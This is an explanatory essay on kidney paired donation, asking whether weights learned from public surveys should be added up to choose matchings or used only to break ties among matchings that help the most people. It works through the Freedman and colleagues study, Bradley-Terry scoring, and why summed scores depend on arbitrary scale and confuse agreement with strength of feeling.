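# Should weights learned from public opinion be summed directly or only break ties?

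## Two ways to use public preferences when not everyone can be helped

Priority setting is the task of deciding who receives a scarce good, such as a donor organ, when some of the people who need it must go without. Committees of specialists usually set the priorities, but a planner can also ask the public. Freedman, Schaich Borg and colleagues (2020) tried this as a proof of concept in *Adapting a Kidney Exchange Algorithm to Align with Human Values*. Survey respondents read short descriptions of two patients at a time and said which of them should get a kidney. A statistical model then used the answers to give each type of potential recipient a number, called a learned weight, which is higher the more often respondents put that type first.

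A planner can use the weights in two ways. The first is to add them up and choose the option with the highest total, in which case one strongly favoured person may count for more than two others. The second is to help as many people as possible and use the weights only to choose between options that help the same number. The choice matters whenever treating the person respondents favour most leaves fewer kidneys for everyone else. Such cases arise naturally in kidney exchange.

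### How kidney exchange works

A person whose kidneys have failed needs either dialysis, in which a machine filters the blood several times a week, or a transplant. Transplant patients tend to live longer and better, but deceased donors supply far too few kidneys. *Optimizing for Fairness in Generalized Kidney Exchange* (2026) reports that over 90,000 people were on the US waiting list in 2025, and that most wait three to five years. A living person can also donate a kidney, and many patients have a relative or friend who is willing. However, around 40% of these donors are medically incompatible with the person they want to help, according to *Operational research approaches and mathematical models for kidney exchange* (Barkel, Colley and colleagues, 2025).

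Blood type is one reason. A type O patient can accept a kidney only from a type O donor, while type A patients can accept O or A, type B patients O or B, and type AB patients any type. Antibodies are the other reason. Even when the blood types are compatible, a patient may have antibodies that would attack the donor's tissue. *Maximum Matchings in Graphs for Allocating Kidney Paired Donation* (Gentry, Mankowski and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of a woman who becomes sensitised to her husband and children through pregnancy. A highly sensitised patient has antibodies against most of the population and is therefore hard to match.

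Kidney exchange lets patients with incompatible donors trade donors. Two pairs can swap if each donor is compatible with the other pair's patient. With three pairs, each donor gives to the next pair's patient, and the last donor gives to the first pair's patient. Both arrangements are called cycles. Surgeons in South Korea performed the first exchanges in 1991, and the Netherlands opened the first national programme in 2004.

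Surgeons normally carry out all the operations in a cycle at the same time, because otherwise a donor whose own patient already had a kidney could back out and leave the next patient with nothing to trade. A three-way swap takes six simultaneous operations, and one illness or unexpected antibody reaction can stop all of them. Most programmes therefore cap cycles at two or three pairs (Caragiannis, Gawron and colleagues, 2026, *Kidney Exchange with Dual Donors*).

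Unlike a cycle, a chain starts with an altruistic donor, who gives a kidney without asking for one in return. The first patient receives that kidney, their donor gives to the second patient, and so on. The last donor gives to someone on the ordinary waiting list or waits to start another chain. Since every patient receives a kidney before their donor gives one, a donor who withdraws shortens the chain, but every pair still waiting has a kidney to exchange, so chains can run longer than cycles. Withdrawals also seem to be rare. Sönmez (2024) reports in *Minimalist Market Design* that they broke only 20 of the 344 chains that one large US programme ran between 2008 and 2016.

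A matching is a set of swaps and chains that can all go ahead together, with no donor used twice. A pool of patients usually allows many matchings, but only one can be carried out. The US Organ Procurement and Transplantation Network (OPTN) noted in *Revising Kidney Paired Donation Pilot Program Priority Points* (2015) that a single run of its software often finds several possible exchanges for the same pair, but each donor can give only once. Someone therefore has to set the criteria the software uses to choose a matching.

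### The two rules

Let M stand for a matching, and let bᵢ(M) be the benefit that M brings to recipient i. In the simplest case this is 1 if the recipient gets a kidney and 0 if not. Let wᵢ be the recipient's learned weight. Under the weighted-sum rule, the planner multiplies each benefit by its weight, adds up the results and takes the matching with the largest total:

maximise Σ wᵢ bᵢ(M) over all feasible matchings M

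Under the tie-breaking rule, the planner first works out the largest number of people that any matching can help. Call it Q. The planner then discards every matching that helps fewer than Q people and consults the weights only to choose among the rest:

maximise Σ wᵢ bᵢ(M) over those matchings M for which Σ bᵢ(M) = Q

The tie-breaking rule is a lexicographic order, named after the way a dictionary sorts words by their first letter and compares the second only when the first letters match. Some exchanges already use this kind of order, although with weights from experts. According to Barkel and colleagues, Spain's national programme first maximises the number of transplants, then prefers many short exchanges to a few long ones, then prefers exchanges with more fallback options, and uses the total weight last.

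A sum can imitate the tie-breaking rule. If the planner adds the same large number to every recipient's weight, helping one more patient always raises the total more than changing which patients are helped, and the original weights then matter only in ties. Gentry and colleagues design weights of this kind for two-way swaps. A weight in a sum can also be large enough to outweigh the number of patients helped. In a policy notice, OPTN (2019) gave 1,000,000 priority points to "orphan" candidates from its own failed exchanges, patients whose donor had already given a kidney when their own transplant fell through. Few other considerations in a sum could offset that many points. The two rules choose differently only if the weights differ enough for a smaller group of patients to have a higher total than a larger one.

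### A tie and a conflict

Freedman and colleagues illustrate the point with two small pools. The simpler one contains three patient-donor pairs. One pair has a patient with type A blood and a donor with type B, and the other two each have a type B patient and a type A donor. The first pair can swap with either of the others, but not both, so two people receive kidneys either way.

This is a real tie. Without weights, the outcome depends on details of the software. That is not the same as drawing lots, because standard solvers return some of the equally large solutions more often than others, according to recent work by Demeulemeester and co-authors that Barkel and colleagues cite. A planner could instead hold a lottery or choose whichever of the two type B patients has the higher learned weight. With the second option, summing the weights directly and using them only to break ties would give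 the kidney to the same person, and nobody would lose a transplant because of the weights.

The other pool has four pairs, numbered here for convenience.

| Pair | Patient's blood type | Donor's blood type | Three-way swap | Two-way swap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | AB | O | included | included |
| 2 | O | A | included | left out |
| 3 | A | AB | included | left out |
| 4 | O | AB | left out | included |

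Pair 1 brings the only type O kidney, and patients 2 and 4 both need it. If patient 2 receives it, donor 2's kidney can go to patient 3 and donor 3's to patient 1, which makes three transplants. If patient 4 receives it, donor 4's kidney can go only to patient 1, which makes two.

Under the tie-breaking rule the planner must take the three-way swap, whatever the weights. Under the weighted-sum rule it depends. Patient 1 gets a kidney in both cases, so w₁ drops out of the comparison, and the two-way swap wins if

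w₄ > w₂ + w₃

Suppose patient 4 has a weight of 3 and patients 2 and 3 each have a weight of 1. The planner then gives patient 4 a kidney, and patients 2 and 3 keep waiting. Freedman and colleagues grant that one might in principle defend this choice, but they rule it out for their own algorithm.

Patient 4 is at a disadvantage to patient 2 under the tie-breaking rule because fewer people can use patient 4's donor's kidney, not because patient 4 is older or sicker. The two patients have the same blood type. Counting only how many patients receive kidneys ignores personal traits that respondents might care about, but it does not give everyone an equal chance.

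When the weights are on patients, the two rules can conflict only if the programme allows exchanges larger than two-way swaps. Gentry and colleagues prove that if a programme allows only two-way swaps and every patient has a positive weight, the matching with the largest total weight also has the largest possible number of transplants. This holds because, for any group of patients that some matching serves, a matching of maximum size also serves all of them, perhaps with different partners. If the matching with the largest total weight fell short of the maximum size, the planner could therefore add patients without dropping any, and the total weight would rise. The guarantee doesn't hold if the weights attach to particular swaps, for instance to avoid long journeys. One such scheme that US officials tested produced about 3% fewer transplants than were possible.

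The New England exchange at first matched patients in order of priority, which did not reduce the number of transplants as long as all swaps were two-way. Once it allowed three-way swaps, this was no longer guaranteed, and the designers switched to maximising the number of transplants. Banning three-way swaps would avoid the conflict between priority and the number of transplants, but fewer patients would receive one. Sönmez, who helped to design the exchange, reports that larger swaps raised the number of transplants by roughly 30% in pools of 25 pairs and by 20% in pools of 100.

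### Three things called weights

So far, the weight wᵢ has measured how much a transplant for one person counts relative to a transplant for someone else, not how much good the transplant does. A planner who thinks that some patients gain more than others can record this in bᵢ, for example as quality-adjusted life years. Barkel and colleagues describe a Dutch study of what would happen if the national programme maximised these years before anything else. The patients chosen would gain considerably more of them, and at most one transplant a year would be lost. That proposal also puts another goal ahead of the number of transplants, but it relies on medical forecasts rather than opinions about who deserves priority.

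Attributes, which are traits such as age or drinking, also have weights. An attribute's weight measures how far the trait moves a recipient up or down, and these weights contribute to the recipient's own weight. In one version of their model, Freedman and colleagues calculated each recipient's score from separate weights for age, drinking and a history of cancer. Modest penalties for age and drinking may together push an older drinker a long way down, even if no respondent ever thought about that combination.

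Finally, a planner has to decide how much each respondent's opinion counts. Freedman and colleagues counted everyone's answers equally. They add that a real exchange should bring in patients, donors, surgeons and others with a stake, and someone would then have to decide whether a surgeon's answer counts for more than a passer-by's. Even a survey that counts all respondents equally can give one patient many times the weight of another.

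### Rankings and amounts

Ordinal information gives the ranking of options, and cardinal information also gives the size of the differences between them. The finishing order of a race is ordinal, and the finishing times are cardinal.

A ranking is all the planner needs in the pool of three pairs, but it is not enough in the pool of four. Suppose respondents rank patient 4 above patient 2, and patient 2 above patient 3. Weights of 1, 0.9 and 0.8 fit this ranking, and patients 2 and 3 then have a combined weight of 1.7, which is more than patient 4's weight of 1. Weights of 1, 0.3 and 0.2 also fit, but they give patients 2 and 3 a combined weight of only 0.5, so patient 4 takes priority.

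Knowing the gaps between patients' weights is not enough to choose a matching under the weighted-sum rule either. If we add 2 to each of the earlier weights of 3, 1 and 1, the gaps stay the same, but patient 4 now has 5 against a combined 6, so the three-way swap has the higher total. The addition would change nothing under the tie-breaking rule, because every matching still in contention helps the same number of people and so gains the same amount. A planner who uses the weighted-sum rule therefore has to know how much it is worth to help anybody at all, as well as how recipients compare with one another.

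Breaking a tie can also occasionally require more than a ranking of patients. One matching may help the highest- and lowest-ranked of four patients while another helps the middle two. This appears to matter little in practice. Freedman and colleagues replaced their learned weights with evenly spaced numbers between 0.993 and 1, in the same order, and their simulated exchange matched each type of patient about as often as before. They used the weights only to break ties in that test, so it doesn't show whether the weights' exact values would matter if they were summed directly.

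Learned weights can be mistaken for measures of how important it is to save each type of patient. The highest weight in the survey was more than four times the next. Freedman and colleagues caution that this gap reflects how seldom respondents passed over the favourite type of patient, and does not mean that saving such a patient is four times as important.

### The dispute

Their stated reason for using the weights only to break ties is that no respondent had to choose between different numbers of patients, so the answers don't show whether one person should ever outweigh two. This objection concerns the evidence, so a better survey might meet it. In *Aligning with Heterogeneous Preferences for Kidney Exchange*, Freedman (2020) makes a stronger moral case, calling it obvious that matching more pairs is better, all else equal. But the four-pair pool is troubling because all else is not equal.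 Respondents see a difference between patient 4 and the two patients who would go without transplants.

Transplant officials disagree about priorities. Spain puts the number of transplants first. Gentry and colleagues interpret a 2006 proposal for a US registry as allowing slightly fewer transplants to meet other goals, and they note that mathematics cannot determine which allocation is best. Neither programme drew its weights from a public survey. A programme that does faces an even harder question, because it must decide whether opinions about who matters more may ever reduce the number of people who get help.

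## How survey answers become weights

Freedman and colleagues obtained their weights from two online surveys they ran between autumn 2016 and summer 2017. Respondents to one survey said which facts about a patient ought to matter, and different respondents to the other chose between patients presented in pairs. The procedure first appeared in Freedman's undergraduate thesis, *Adapting a Kidney Exchange Algorithm to Incorporate Human Values* (2017), and the full team published it as a conference paper in 2018 and a journal article in 2020. The thesis includes both questionnaires and the number of votes on every question, so readers can check the scores against the choices they are based on.

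### Which attributes may count

The team recruited 100 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks, and paid each $0.85. Respondents read a short description of the kidney waiting list and imagined a country writing a policy for it. The team then asked each respondent for four factors that the policy "morally ought to take into account" and four that it ought not to. The questions were open-ended so that the researchers would not choose the candidate factors themselves.

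Two researchers sorted the answers into categories. They dropped factors that exchanges already consider, such as medical compatibility, and kept a category only if more answers favoured it than opposed it. Most respondents did not accept race as a factor, for example. Eight categories remained. The last column below gives the favourable answers as a share of all answers that mentioned the category.

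| Category | Ought to count | Ought not to count | Share in favour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Age | 80 | 10 | 89% |
| Health behaviour (such as diet and drug use) | 53 | 5 | 91% |
| General health (such as cancer) | 44 | 9 | 83% |
| Dependents | 18 | 5 | 78% |
| Criminal record | 9 | 4 | 69% |
| Expected future after surgery | 8 | 1 | 89% |
| Contribution to society | 7 | 3 | 70% |
| Attitude | 6 | 0 | 100% |

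Only the top three attributes went into the next survey, because favourable answers dropped sharply from 44 for general health to 18 for dependents. This cut-off selects the attributes that came to mind most often, which may not be the ones that most people would accept. Respondents who mentioned a patient's expected future were about as favourable to it as to age, although only nine answers mentioned it. Freedman and colleagues acknowledge the problem and suggest that 30 of the 100 respondents might have approved of using criminal records if asked directly. They also think that age probably gained from appearing as the example in the instructions.

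Other researchers have chosen different attributes. *Can AI Model the Complexities of Human Moral Decision-Making?* (2025), a qualitative study of kidney allocation decisions, lists dependents and criminal record among the non-medical factors that the public considers morally relevant. In *Indecision Modeling*, McElfresh, Chan and colleagues (2020), four of whom had also worked on the earlier surveys, described patients by age, drinking and number of young dependents. Answers to their questions might give priority to a parent of small children, whereas having children makes no difference with the three attributes that Freedman's team kept.

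### Eight patients and 28 choices

The researchers next gave each attribute two values. A patient was either 30 or 70 years old, had either one alcoholic drink a month or five a day before diagnosis, and had either no other major health problems or skin cancer in remission. They made the younger patients 30 rather than 20 so that the heavy drinkers among them would not also be breaking the law. They specified drinking before diagnosis because patients who drink afterwards lose their place on the waiting list.

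Three attributes with two values each give eight patient profiles, which make 28 pairs. A new group of 289 respondents, paid $1 each, judged every pair, for a total of 8,092 comparisons. The questions came in random order, and half of the respondents saw the two patients in each pair in the opposite order. Swapping the patients made little difference to the results.

Respondents imagined that a kidney had just become available and that they had to give it to one of two patients. Both patients had joined the waiting list at the same time, lived in the same neighbourhood and were compatible with the kidney. This is simpler than an exchange because neither patient brings a donor. Respondents took an average of seven minutes to complete the survey, or at most about 15 seconds per pair.

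The sample was varied but not representative. Participants ranged in age from 19 to 70 and in political views from extremely liberal to extremely conservative. However, Freedman reports in the thesis that almost half were between 26 and 35 and almost three-quarters were white.

Using only two values for each attribute also affects what the survey can show. Five drinks a day is about 150 times as much alcohol as one a month, while the two ages are 40 years apart. If the survey had compared patients aged 30 and 40 and left the drinking levels as they were, age would probably have mattered less relative to drinking. The answers also don't give a score for a 50-year-old or a moderate drinker, so a planner would have to guess where such patients fall between the two extremes.

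Respondents also had to choose one of the patients, even if they would rather not have decided. To test how much this matters, McElfresh and colleagues put 15 kidney questions to 62 people who could choose to flip a coin and to 60 others who could not. The first group chose the coin in 275 of 930 answers. If people do this only when the patients seem equally deserving, then ignoring the coin flips, or counting each as half a vote for each patient, should give roughly the same proportions as in the second group, but neither method did.

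| Treatment of indecision | Votes for the more popular patient | Votes for the other patient | Odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| No coin allowed | 751 | 149 | 5.0 to 1 |
| Coin allowed, flips ignored | 581 | 74 | 7.9 to 1 |
| Coin allowed, flips split evenly | 718.5 | 211.5 | 3.4 to 1 |

These are totals over all 15 questions from two fairly small groups, but the differences were statistically significant. The differences matter for learned weights because Freedman's team calculated the weights from such odds. People may also change their answers when they see the same pair again. *On The Stability of Moral Preferences* (2024) examines this problem.

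### The Bradley-Terry model

To turn choices into numbers, the team used the Bradley-Terry model, which statisticians also use to rate sports teams from their results. The model gives each profile i a positive score pᵢ. The probability that a respondent chooses i over j is then

P(i over j) = pᵢ / (pᵢ + pⱼ)

The ratio of two scores therefore gives the odds of choosing one profile over the other. If one patient has a score of 3 and another has a score of 1, the model predicts that respondents will choose the first patient three times out of four.

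Freedman and colleagues illustrate this with three patients, a, b and c, and 100 judgements of each pair. Respondents choose a over b 63 times, a over c 72 times and b over c 58 times. Only the ratios between scores affect the predictions, so we can set a's score to 1. To match the first result exactly, b would need a score of 37/63, or about 0.59. To match the second, c would need 28/72, or about 0.39. But those scores predict that respondents choose b over c 60 times in 100, rather than the actual 58.

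No set of scores can match all three results exactly, because only two scores can still be adjusted. The software therefore finds the scores that make all the answers together most probable, a method called maximum likelihood. The resulting scores are 0.57 for b and 0.40 for c, which imply probabilities of about 0.64, 0.71 and 0.59. Each is within about one percentage point of the observed share.

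Eight profiles give seven scores to adjust and 28 results to match. The next table lists the scores that the team estimated directly from the answers and later used as weights. It also shows how often respondents chose each profile over the others, and the scores from a second version of the model.

| Age | Drinking | Other health | Chosen | Direct score | Attribute-based score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
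| 30 | rare | healthy | 94.0% | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| 30 | rare | cancer | 76.8% | 0.236 | 0.291 |
| 30 | frequent | healthy | 63.2% | 0.103 | 0.132 |
| 70 | rare | healthy | 56.1% | 0.070 | 0.089 |
| 30 | frequent | cancer | 43.5% | 0.036 | 0.038 |
| 70 | rare | cancer | 36.3% | 0.024 | 0.026 |
| 70 | frequent | healthy | 23.6% | 0.011 | 0.012 |
| 70 | frequent | cancer | 6.4% | 0.003 | 0.003 |

The second version estimates an effect for each attribute instead of a score for each profile. According to the BradleyTerry2 software manual, *Bradley-Terry Models in R* (2025), the effects add up on the logarithm of the score, so they multiply on the score itself. Being 70 multiplies a patient's score by 0.089, frequent drinking by 0.132 and cancer by 0.291. A young patient who drinks frequently and has had cancer therefore gets a score of 0.132 × 0.291, or 0.038.

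Freedman and colleagues' published tables list 0.038 beside the 70-year-old who rarely drinks and is otherwise healthy, which appears to be a layout mistake. The rows are ordered from the most to the least popular profile, but the attribute-based column seems to be ordered by the profiles' identification numbers. The column above corrects this, and all the products then match their profiles. Both versions rank the eight profiles in the same order.

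The attribute-based version needs only three estimated effects, and it could be extended to more attributes without asking about every combination. But it assumes that each drawback reduces the odds by the same factor regardless of the patient's other attributes. A respondent who forgives heavy drinking in the young but not in the old does not fit that assumption.

### Where the model and the answers disagree

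The vote counts in Freedman's thesis show how well the direct scores match the actual choices. Some pairs fit well and others don't.

| First patient | Second patient | Votes | Share choosing the first | Share the scores predict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30, frequent, healthy | 30, rare, cancer | 88 to 201 | 30% | 30% |
| 30, rare, healthy | 30, rare, cancer | 258 to 31 | 89% | 81% |
| 30, rare, healthy | 70, frequent, cancer | 275 to 14 | 95% | 99.7% |
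| 30, frequent, cancer | 70, rare, healthy | 151 to 138 | 52% | 34% |

The scores of the most and least popular profiles imply odds of 361 to 1, but the actual votes between them give odds of about 20 to 1. The larger figure comes from fitting all 28 pairs at once. The least popular profile gets a tiny score because it usually loses to profiles that usually lose to the favourite, even though 14 people chose it over the favourite. A few careless answers to each question could explain why the actual odds were never much higher than 20 to 1 for any pair of patients.

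In the last row, a small majority preferred the young patient with both drawbacks to the 70-year-old with neither, yet the older patient's score is almost twice as high. This is because the model also counts comparisons with the other six profiles, where the older patient did better. That is a reasonable way to build a ranking, but a planner who followed the majority in each pair would rank the young patient higher. So even the order of the weights, which a tie-breaking rule relies on, depends partly on the method.

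The number of comparisons also makes the estimates look more certain than they are. The model as described in the BradleyTerry2 manual treats all comparisons as independent, but these 8,092 came from only 289 people, who made 28 each. They are less informative than comparisons from 8,092 different people would be. The team also pooled everyone's answers into one set of scores, although Freedman points out in the 2020 follow-up that their preferences varied greatly.

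### What a score measures

A score measures how reliably respondents choose one type of patient over the others, not how strongly they prefer it. Suppose 95 out of 100 people slightly prefer patient A to patient B, and the other 5 slightly prefer B. The model gives A a score 19 times as high as B's. Now suppose 60 people think it far more important to save patient C than patient D, and the other 40 slightly prefer D. C's score is only 1.5 times as high as D's.

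The problem becomes extreme when respondents agree completely, because maximum likelihood can then produce infinite estimates, as the BradleyTerry2 manual warns. If all 289 people had chosen the young, healthy, rarely drinking patient every time, no finite score would have fit their answers best, even though their agreement would not mean that this patient's transplant was infinitely more important than anyone else's.

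In a milder example from the survey, about 96% of answers favoured the patient who drank less when two patients differed only in drinking, and about 93% favoured the younger patient when they differed only in age. But when respondents had to choose between a 30-year-old heavy drinker and a 70-year-old who rarely drank, both otherwise healthy, 180 chose the younger patient and 109 the older. Agreement that an attribute matters is therefore a poor guide to how much it matters when it conflicts with another.

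The scores may also reflect how much more important people consider one patient than another. If people have a definite sense of each patient's importance but make random errors when they compare two of them, they will make fewer errors when the difference is large. How often they choose one patient over the other then indicates the size of the difference. Under a common assumption about the errors, which McElfresh and colleagues also make, this leads to the Bradley-Terry formula.

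In this account, however, the logarithm of the score measures importance. The top two profiles differ by 0.764 in score and the bottom two by only 0.009, but the differences in logarithms are almost the same, 1.44 and 1.41. Logarithms also do not determine how much it is worth to help anyone at all. And the argument works only if respondents disagree because of errors. If some sincerely believe that age should not matter, the votes measure how common that belief is, not how much better it is to save the younger patient.

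Freedman and colleagues describe the scores as one measure of the value that respondents collectively place on saving each type of patient. But they also say that the ideal weights are presumably higher for profiles with higher scores and need not be proportional to those scores. The second statement is easier to defend, and it supports using the scores to rank patients, though the order is somewhat uncertain when scores are close.

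The scores also mix medical benefit with other reasons for priority. One respondent may choose the 30-year-old because a younger patient will probably gain more years of life, and another because the 70-year-old has already lived a long time. Heavy drinking may suggest a worse prognosis to some people and personal blame to others. The survey gave no forecast of how long either patient would live, so the answers can't separate these motives. If a planner multiplied the learned weight by the expected years of life gained from each transplant, age could count twice.

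### A proof of concept

Because the study was only a proof of concept, Freedman and colleagues do not recommend using its weights in a real exchange. They would want medical experts to help choose the attributes, and they would allow each attribute more than two values. They would also want the people making the judgements to have access to expert advice, for instance on the prognosis of someone with skin cancer in remission. But they doubt that medical training helps much in deciding whether having small children should affect a patient's priority. They say the study found no fundamental technical obstacle to collecting moral judgements, modelling them and building the results into a matching algorithm.

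## What the weights do when they are summed directly

Freedman and colleagues never used their scores to compare groups of different sizes. But the scores are public, so it is easy to work out which patients a planner would choose by adding up each group's scores. The team did not calculate any of the totals below.

A patient with the most popular profile, a 30-year-old who rarely drinks and is otherwise healthy, has a weight of 1.000. Seven patients, one from each of the other profiles, have a combined weight of 0.483. A planner who sums the weights would therefore save the first patient over all seven others. The first patient also outweighs 14 people who are 70 but otherwise have the same profile, and it takes 362 people with the least popular profile to outweigh that patient.

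An exchange is unlikely to face a choice between one patient and hundreds, but chains can make the difference in the number of transplants fairly large. Suppose an altruistic donor could start a chain of transplants for ten 70-year-old patients who rarely drink and are otherwise healthy. The same kidney could instead go to one patient with the most popular profile, whose own donor is compatible with nobody else in the pool. The ten patients have a combined weight of 0.700, which is less than the single patient's weight, so the weighted-sum rule would choose the single transplant.

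Freedman and colleagues consider it inappropriate to sum the weights directly because respondents only compared one patient with one other. Their example is a choice between two patients with the most popular profile and three who are young and healthy but drink heavily. Summing would favour the two, with a total weight of 2.000 against 0.310 for the three, although respondents were never asked to make this choice.

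Respondents might have agreed with some of these choices if the team had asked. The way the model turns votes into numbers gives stronger reasons for doubt.

### The same ranking on a different scale

The answers determine the ratio between two Bradley-Terry scores, but not how that ratio relates to the importance of saving each patient. To see why, let uᵢ be the importance of saving a patient of type i, and let k measure how closely respondents' choices follow importance. The chance that a respondent chooses i over j might then be

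P(i over j) = uᵢᵏ / (uᵢᵏ + uⱼᵏ)

If one patient is twice as important as another, respondents choose that patient two-thirds of the time when k is 1 and four-fifths of the time when k is 2. The survey measures only uᵢᵏ, the score pᵢ. The score itself measures importance if k is 1, and its square root does if k is 2. Both assumptions predict the same answers to all 28 questions, so surveying more people could not show which is right.

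Taking square roots of the weights leaves the ranking unchanged but reverses the choice between one patient and seven. The patient with the top profile still has a weight of 1, but the other seven patients' weights now add up to about 1.58, so the seven are chosen. The choice changes when k is a little under 1.5. With square roots, one patient with the top profile outweighs only three of the 70-year-olds instead of 14, and 19 people with the least popular profile instead of 361.

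This problem also arises in other models of choice. *Quantifying Theory in Politics* (2023), a paper on statistical methods in political science, shows that two logit models, the family that includes Bradley-Terry, can have different amounts of random error and still generate identical data. SAS's *The BCHOICE Procedure*, a software manual, describes the effects estimated by such models as relative to the random part of people's choices. A large effect can therefore mean that an attribute matters a lot or that people apply it consistently.

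The four-pair pool from earlier illustrates how much the choice depends on the scale of the weights. The two-way swap helps patient 4 at the expense of patients 2 and 3. Each of these three patients can have any of the eight profiles, giving 512 combinations. The last column below shows how many of them lead the weighted-sum rule to choose the two-way swap and give up a transplant. All four sets of weights rank the profiles in the same order.

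| Numbers used as weights | Top profile | Other seven together | Combinations that lose a transplant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published scores | 1.000 | 0.483 | 135 |
| Square roots of the scores | 1.000 | 1.575 | 109 |
| Share of comparisons in which respondents chose the profile | 0.940 | 3.059 | 74 |
| Evenly spaced numbers from 0.993 to 1 | 1.000 | 6.972 | 0 |

These counts show that a planner could lose a transplant in about a quarter of the combinations or in none, without changing the order in which respondents ranked the profiles. They are not forecasts, because real patients would not be spread evenly over the eight profiles. Freedman and colleagues mention taking square roots and expect it to make almost no difference, which is reasonable for weights that only break ties, as theirs did.

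If respondents differ only through random error, the logarithms of the scores measure importance better than the scores themselves, but they can't be summed directly. The logarithm of the top score is 0 and all the others are negative, so a transplant for anyone below the top score would lower the total. The planner would first have to add a constant to every weight.

Even perfect data on choices between two patients would not determine this constant. In *Distortion of AI Alignment*, a study of how developers train language models on people's choices between pairs of answers, Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025) point out that if one person's choices follow the Bradley-Terry model and we could observe each choice many times, we could recover how much that person values each option, but only up to an added constant. The constant does not matter when the aim is to find the best single option, as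 it is in their setting, but it matters in kidney exchange because matchings help different numbers of people and each additional patient adds the constant once more.

Economists who study school admissions have a similar difficulty. *Allocating Students to Schools* (2025) describes models that measure a family's preferences by how far it would travel for a better school. This gives the numbers a unit, but the families who gain cannot compensate the others in kilometres, and the paper concludes that total or average utility is not a justified measure of welfare in this case. A kidney exchange does have a natural unit, one more transplant. A survey could ask how many transplants for one type of patient are worth as much as one for another, and the answers would fix both the scale and the constant.

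### Agreement counts as strength of feeling

A score can be high because many people agree, even if none of them feels strongly. When scores are summed directly, that agreement determines how many patients of one kind outweigh one of another. Suppose the ratio of two patients' scores equals the odds that a respondent prefers one to the other. If 99 out of 100 respondents slightly prefer patient A to patient B, A's score is 99 times B's, so one patient like A outweighs 98 like B. If only 60 out of 100 prefer patient C to patient D, C's score is 1.5 times D's, so two patients like D outweigh one like C, even if the 60 believe that C's transplant is ten times as important.

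A 60% share can also come about in different ways. *Is Complexity the Problem?* (Si, 2026) explains that each person may choose the more popular option 60% of the time, or 60% of people may always choose it while the rest never do. The first case would suggest that people see little difference between the options, at least if they find them easy to compare. The second would suggest that people disagree, but would not show how much either side cares.

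Si illustrates this with an experiment on snacks. Participants chose KitKat over M&M's 84% of the time and M&M's over fruit snacks 58% of the time. If everyone shared one scale of value, KitKat should have beaten fruit snacks more often than it beat M&M's, but it did so only 61% of the time. People may find chocolate hard to compare with fruit, but a mixture of people with fixed tastes, many of whom always prefer the fruit, would produce the same figures even if no one found the choice hard. In this experiment and another on images, differences between people explained the results better than difficult comparisons did.

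The same uncertainty affects the choice between a young heavy drinker and an old patient who rarely drinks, on which respondents were divided. Some may have been unsure how to weigh age against drinking, and so may have made mistakes even though one transplant was, by their own standards, much more important. Others may have firmly disagreed with each other. The score combines these cases into one number.

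*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) proves that when a Bradley-Terry model pools answers from people who disagree, it ranks the options by Borda count, the average share of comparisons that each option wins. The eight patient profiles fit this result, since ranking them by score gives the same order as ranking them by how often respondents chose them. A Borda count does not reflect how much anyone cares about the outcome.

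Their main example is an imaginary chatbot that advises students on applying to college. Most of its users come from well-off families and would slightly prefer not to read about the Pell Grant, which is aid for low-income students, but a minority depend on that information. The model gives a low score to including the information because most users vote against it, although including it would do more good on average. In the kidney survey, a minority might likewise feel strongly that age should not count, and the scores would not reflect how strongly they feel.

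More answers of the same kind would not solve the problem. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that even with unlimited comparisons, no method can always correctly rank the options by average utility, let alone measure the differences between them. Gölz and colleagues are somewhat more optimistic because they assume that people choose less consistently when they see less difference between options, so votes carry some information about strength of feeling. But even under that assumption, if people choose the best possible option over the worst about 99% of the time, the best available option can, in the worst case, have about 2.5 times the average utility of the one a voting rule selects. This bound applies to every rule when each person makes one comparison, and to the Borda count even when each makes several. Few real surveys are likely to be this unfavourable.

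Siththaranjan and colleagues show that the ranking does match average utility if people's departures from the average are independent and follow the same distribution for every option. That condition seems unlikely to hold for the kidney survey, because someone who thinks age irrelevant will value all four older profiles more highly than the average respondent does. Even where it holds, it guarantees only the ranking, which is not enough for a sum.

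Some models try to improve on Bradley-Terry by giving each respondent a separate measure of reliability. *Aggregate-then-Calibrate for Human-centered Assessment with Theoretical Guarantees* (2026) describes several, in which people who answer inconsistently have less influence on the scores. This could reduce the effect of careless answers, but the models still assume one set of scores for everybody, so a respondent who sincerely disagrees with the majority may look unreliable and lose influence.

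A better remedy would be to ask respondents to rate each option numerically. Siththaranjan and colleagues show that ordinary regression on such ratings recovers the average utility. They also warn that it gives more influence to people with extreme views, which could be dangerous. Someone who wanted to help younger patients could exaggerate their ratings. Survey designers can work on these problems, whereas the published scores contain no separate measure of intensity to correct.

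Weighted sums do not inherently have the problem of scale or confuse agreement with intensity. In *Welfare as a Guiding Principle for Machine Learning*, Rosenfeld and Xu (2026) recommend weighted sums for computer systems that allocate scarce resources, but they expect a planner to choose the weights deliberately, for instance to give more help to people on low incomes. The planner may choose badly, but the weights still represent a judgement of how much each person's benefit should count, which is what the sum requires. Rosenfeld and Xu add that equal weights are also a value judgement.

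### Compromises that no weights can select

Another problem would remain even if the weights were exactly right. Suppose the patients belong to two groups and three matchings are possible. Matching X gives ten transplants to the first group and none to the second, Y does the reverse, and Z gives four to each. If a group's utility is the number of transplants it receives, the outcomes are (10, 0), (0, 10) and (4, 4).

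Let a and b be the weights of the two groups. The totals are 10a for X, 10b for Y and 4a + 4b for Z. The larger of a and b is at least their average, so the better of X and Y scores at least 5a + 5b, which is more than Z's total. Therefore no positive weights select Z, even if the planner thinks it is the best outcome. Yet Z is Pareto efficient, meaning that neither X nor Y helps one group more without helping the other less.

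A graph with one group's utility on each axis shows why. The straight line from X to Y passes through (5, 5), and Z lies below it. Changing the weights changes the slope of the lines along which the weighted sum is constant, but X or Y always has the highest sum.

Engineers encountered the same difficulty when balancing objectives such as cost and strength. Das and Dennis (1997), in *A Closer Look at Drawbacks of Minimizing Weighted Sums of Objectives*, explain geometrically why weighted sums can find every part of the efficient set only if it forms a convex curve, one without dents. They describe this limit as already well known. *ParetoChat* (2026), a paper on software for choosing between competing objectives, calls efficient outcomes that no weights can select "unsupported" and notes that they can occur when the options are discrete. Matchings are discrete because an exchange can't carry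 out half a swap.

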